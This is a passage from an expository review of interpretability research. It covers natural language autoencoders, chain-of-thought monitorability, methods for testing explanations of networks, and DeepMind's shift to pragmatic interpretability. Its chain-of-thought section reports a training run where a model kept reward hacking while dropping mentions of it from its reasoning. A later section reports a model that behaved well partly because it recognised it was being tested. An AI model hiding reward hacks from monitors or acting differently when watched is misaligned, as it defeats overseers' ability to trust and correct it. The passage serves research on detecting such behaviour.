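where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Gradient descent trains the reconstructor to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a good reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. This training brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

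These scores are compatible with the 10 per cent figure for the J-space because the Jacobian lens measures how much of a vector consists of a few word directions, while the autoencoder measures how much of the vector another network can reconstruct from a few hundred words. Given a description such as "a formal history of a Korean court that breaks off in the middle of a name", a copy of the model can roughly reconstruct the activations such a text would produce, even if few of the word directions are active. Text can therefore carry most of the variance at the layers tested, but the remaining 20 to 40 per cent could still matter, as the J-space's small share does.

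The method also uses about 500 tokens per description, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, even at a single layer.

### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Suppose an activation is always 1 or −1. A verbalizer could write "Tuesday" for 1 and "Wednesday" for −1, and a reconstructor could learn to turn those words back into the numbers. The reconstruction would be perfect, but a reader would learn nothing from the text about what the activation represents.

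In some runs of early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the final versions for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes information.

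A description in plain language can still be false. The researchers used Haiku 4.5 to check the descriptions' statements about the original text against it. A substantial share were wrong, and this share stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

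False statements can help reconstruction if they are related to the text. Removing true statements from a description lowered the score most on average, but removing related false statements lowered it more than removing unrelated ones. For example, a wrong title from the right country and period still brings the reconstructor close to the right vector. Training therefore rewards a description that helps the reconstructor, even if some of its statements are false.

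Statements about what the model is doing with the text are much harder to check, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. The descriptions may sound plausible partly because the first stage of training used plausible accounts of a model's reasoning written by Opus 4.5. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate study, does not classify even an implausible description as false. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, it is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involves something about dogs. This is a serious problem for alien representations, because the verbalizer might produce a strange description that readers dismiss, or a sensible one that is wrong.

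Interventions provide better evidence. Opus 4.6 normally rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of the model's activations at the end of the first line, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added change was strong enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the method succeeded only about half the time.

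In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the activations, led to more odd numbers. The edit didn't alter any mention of odd or even, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward rather than promoting a word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

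An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They later found such examples.

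A correct description of a representation's content still leaves out how the model encodes it, even when the content is familiar and the encoding is not. The model that counts characters might be accurately described with the sentence "this line is about 42 characters long", but that wouldn't reveal that the model stores the count along a curve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

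### Written reasoning under reinforcement learning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, unlike an autoencoder's descriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about the model's internal representations. The same was true of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers.

The written steps can still help the model reach an answer, because it receives them back as input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed word directions from Sonnet 4.5, its scores on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered at once. The text seems to store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations. Written reasoning is also useful for supervision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially far more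 effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder to read. The reward typically depends on whether the final answer is right, so training favours reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not people can follow it. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from alignment researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes the readability of most written reasoning to pretraining on human language. On this view, reasoning starts out readable, and later training can make it less so. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to monitor this reasoning "new and fragile".

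The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example, mixed languages and was often hard to follow. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the model by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded its next model for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly reduced performance. Someone who knew the languages could still read much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, so the mixing is not evidence of alien concepts.

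Some rewards damage readability more directly. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that support it or don't affect it. In one task, a model had to track a series of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. Its abbreviations became so short that a reader could no longer tell for certain which state it was tracking, although the content was still as simple as heads or tails.

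A penalty on the content of the reasoning can have a worse effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

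| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second row is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the use of hacking terms fell much more. Anyone who judged the model by how often those terms appeared would have thought it was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more.

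In a comparable run where the scoring process did not have access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs.

Models may also be able to change their written reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than all current models on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

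None of these changes in the text shows that the models' internal concepts became less human, because a model that stops mentioning a shortcut may still represent it as before. Researchers would have to compare activations from before and after the training to find out.

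## Testing whether an explanation of a network is true and complete

Explanations of neural networks often look convincing until someone shows that they are wrong or incomplete. Two teams gave different accounts of how the same kind of network combines shuffles, and each supported its account with experiments. A text description of a model's activations can contain false statements even when the activations can be reconstructed well from it. An explanation is true if the network really works that way, and complete if it covers everything that matters to the behaviour in question.

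Researchers test explanations in four main ways. They can ask people to predict what activates part of a network, have a language model make similar predictions, replace part of the network with the explanation, or use the explanation to prove that the network has at least a certain accuracy. The tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but proofs have so far worked only for very small networks.

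### Predictions by people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer vision models are easier to understand, using 767 units from nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new pictures activated it more.

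People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, against 50 per cent for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), although the largest had 13 times as many weights and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about a million. This counts against the part of Olah's curve where more capable image models become easier to understand.

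The 80 per cent accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the new pictures were those in the dataset that produced the unit's most extreme responses. Accuracy fell sharply with slightly less extreme pictures. People could therefore recognise what caused a unit's most extreme responses, but often could not predict its more ordinary ones.

People can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. *Scale Alone* found ResNet-50 slightly more interpretable than another model, ViT-B/32, because participants chose correctly 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, probably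 because the weakly activating pictures helped them rule out one of the options. Subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by 27 points to 23.

The same researchers then designed a task with no wrong option to rule out. Participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected a feature to be active. They scored 86 on the features of a standard classifier and between 71 and 80 on those of four general-purpose models of similar size, on a scale where 50 is chance. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the four general-purpose models, but located them least accurately.

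The researchers suggest that general-purpose models may have developed "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. But across the six models, the best predictor of the scores was how tightly a model's features concentrated on one part of a picture. A feature that responds to half of a street scene gives people few clues about what it represents, even if the concept is ordinary.

Human studies are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars.

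### Predictions by language models

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, at each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

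Predicting every activation is slow, so researchers now often use simpler tasks. In detection, a language model reads a description of a unit and decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the way researchers build these tasks can give away the answers. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, fuzzing passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marks on average, and those that didn't had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks in a passage and compares the count with a given number, the count expected when a passage doesn't activate the feature. The rule scored 96.9 per cent, while language models that had read the descriptions scored 83.8 per cent. A version that had to estimate the expected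 number from the unlabelled passages scored 90.2 per cent on new features, where the language models scored 84.4 per cent.

Predicting activations has a similar problem. Neuronpedia cuts each excerpt around the feature's peak, so 91.3 per cent of the activating excerpts peak at the middle token. Predicting full activation there and zero elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.73 without using any description.

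The descriptions still carry real information. When Chen cut the excerpts at random places, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. Chen also found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report what a rule that ignores the description would get.

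The scores are also unstable. In one experiment on a small language model, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the random choice of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in prediction scores, and the design of the sparse autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The ten best features on one set of passages had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another.

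Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the prediction test to images and checked it in a study with people. Standard measures of an autoencoder's quality take less work, but they did not correlate with this test or with one another, so they can't replace it.

Even a perfect score would show only that a description predicts when a unit is active, not how the rest of the network uses that activity.

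### Replacing a part with its explanation

Researchers can test more of an explanation by using it to run the network. They remove a component, put the activations that the explanation predicts in its place, and measure how much worse the network performs. For a sparse autoencoder, the replacement is the rebuilt activation vector. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compare the damage with that from setting the activations to zero:

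(loss with rebuilt activations − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2, and it rises to 2.4 with the rebuilt activations and to 10 with zeros, the damage is 0.4 out of 8, or 5 per cent. That sounds small because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive. But Bushnaq warned that in a good language model, even a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability.

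Replacing activations with ones predicted from a written description is a more demanding test, because the description has to contain all the information. Researchers at Goodfire used this test when they simulated neurons' strong activations from short descriptions.

An explanation can pass a replacement test and still be incomplete. Méloux and colleagues give an example with an input X, which is either 0 or 1. The network copies X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output is still right every time if B is fixed at 0, so the explanation that only A matters passes the test, and so does the explanation that only B matters, for the same reason. Choosing the simpler one doesn't help, because the two explanations are equally simple.

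To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to give a unit a value it would not normally have. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. The explanation that includes both units correctly predicts the result of every such change.

Large networks often contain duplicates of this kind, like the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make a vowel follow "an". With only two units, researchers can easily see which changes to try. In a large network, the duplicates may work only in some contexts, so researchers may not know which changes would separate rival explanations.

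### Proving how accurate the network must be

A proof can cover every possible input, while interventions on large networks can test only a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

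They then used this explanation to prove that a network must reach some minimum accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs would also prove this, without any explanation. A good explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which inputs the proof can treat together.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
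| Use the network's division into separate paths | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer ahead by 5 points. If the only unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3, the answer is certain to be right. If there are two such parts, the proof has to allow for a change of 6, so it fails even if the two parts nearly always cancel out.

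An ordinary ablation is a much easier test to pass. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the part is unimportant, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of several small unexplained parts. They regard the way errors from such parts accumulate as a key obstacle to short proofs, and suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel.

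A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is false. The proof that reached 70.2 per cent used a clever way of limiting the sum of two quantities. Without it, a proof based on the same explanation guaranteed only 34.9 per cent. But when Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. They were useful in the dispute over shuffling, where interventions had seemed to support an explanation even in a network it could not fit. However, the method needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but which nobody has for answering a medical question helpfully.

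### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. Méloux and colleagues compare this error to mistakes in AI research, where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

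Heap and colleagues looked for such mistakes by training sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies could not predict text, yet descriptions of their features often got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models' features. The scores differed more in the smallest models. In related work that Chen cites, autoencoders with random feature directions also scored close to trained ones.

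A likely reason is that even a random network gives each token its own vector, and later layers preserve many of the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to one word, such as "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that feature correctly. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

The description of the "Tuesday" feature is true, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept of Tuesday. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the scores had missed. In later layers, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

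To guard against this mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network. If k of B copies do at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 copies do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Researchers commonly require p to be below 0.05, and 20 copies can be enough to reach that.

In this test on BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the copies. Without the comparison, a researcher would have credited the trained layers with information about sentiment that random layers preserve nearly as well.

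A claim that training produced a representation needs at least a comparison with networks that have the same layout but random weights. Researchers should choose which weights to randomise based on the claim. When Méloux and colleagues searched a small language model for the latitude and longitude of places, they kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so they had added or preserved something useful.

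Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because it shows that a finding depends on training but not that the explanation is the only one that fits. Interventions also need this comparison. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that some methods for matching a proposed algorithm to a network's activations can succeed even on random networks.

### A representation that nobody can name

Most of these tests begin with an explanation, so they don't apply directly to a representation that nobody can describe. Pierucci and colleagues propose studying such a representation before interpreting it, much as astronomers can catalogue an object by its position before they know what it is. Their approach has four steps:

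1. Locate the representation with coordinates or a procedure that other researchers can repeat.
2. Determine when it is present and when it is absent.
3. Change it, and measure the effects on later computation and on behaviour.
4. Only then ask what it means.

Requiring that others can find the same structure again would exclude many candidates. For example, most of the transcoder features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B did not recur when researchers retrained the transcoder. Comparing against randomised copies of the network is also useful, because changing a direction in a random network can change its output too.

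A representation that passes all these checks may still have an ordinary meaning that nobody has thought of. Researchers struggled to find the board in Othello-GPT with simple probes until they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Failing to find a meaning can't prove that there isn't one, though some failures would be more informative than others.

Researchers could check for lack of effort by mixing the mystery representation with familiar ones whose labels the investigators cannot see. They can create the familiar ones by training a network on data with a hidden variable they chose. If the investigators identify nearly all the familiar representations but not the mystery one, lack of effort becomes a less likely explanation. The test would be fairer if some of the familiar representations used unusual codes, such as the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses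 to count characters.

Investigators could also track how well their descriptions predict the activations as they get more time and better tools. If the predictions are still improving when the investigators stop, they have stopped too early. If the predictions level off while another network learns to predict the activations accurately from the same examples, the examples contain a pattern that people are missing.

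People might also learn from examples to predict the activations without being able to explain how, as the grandmasters partly did with AlphaZero's ideas. The representation would then be closer to a new but learnable concept. If people still could not predict the activations after long practice, but another network could, the representation would be the best candidate for a distinction with no human counterpart. Researchers would still have to rule out that it was a jumble of ordinary heuristics, perhaps by checking whether it separates into parts that people can name.

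People can also make the opposite mistake and give an alien representation a familiar name that doesn't fit. The confident but inaccurate answers about DINOv2's features show how easily people can believe they understand a feature. A search limited to unnamed features would miss such cases.

### From complete explanation to practical use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would use whatever methods helped with specific safety problems and judge its progress by measurable tasks.

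The team said that a nearly complete account of a large network still seemed far out of reach. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, but it didn't know how small the remaining error had to be or what a given error meant for understanding the network. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this mostly proved false.

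Partial understanding had meanwhile become useful. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become better at recognising that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to explain the whole model to do this.

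The DeepMind team did not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with more time, or call for it to stop. Robert Wiblin was blunter in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, writing that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Some alignment researchers objected to the new approach, arguing that focusing on near-term usefulness steers people away from basic scientific discoveries, whose benefits are hard to predict.

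Anthropic also reports that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models. It says that translating a model's inner workings into plain language can make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.
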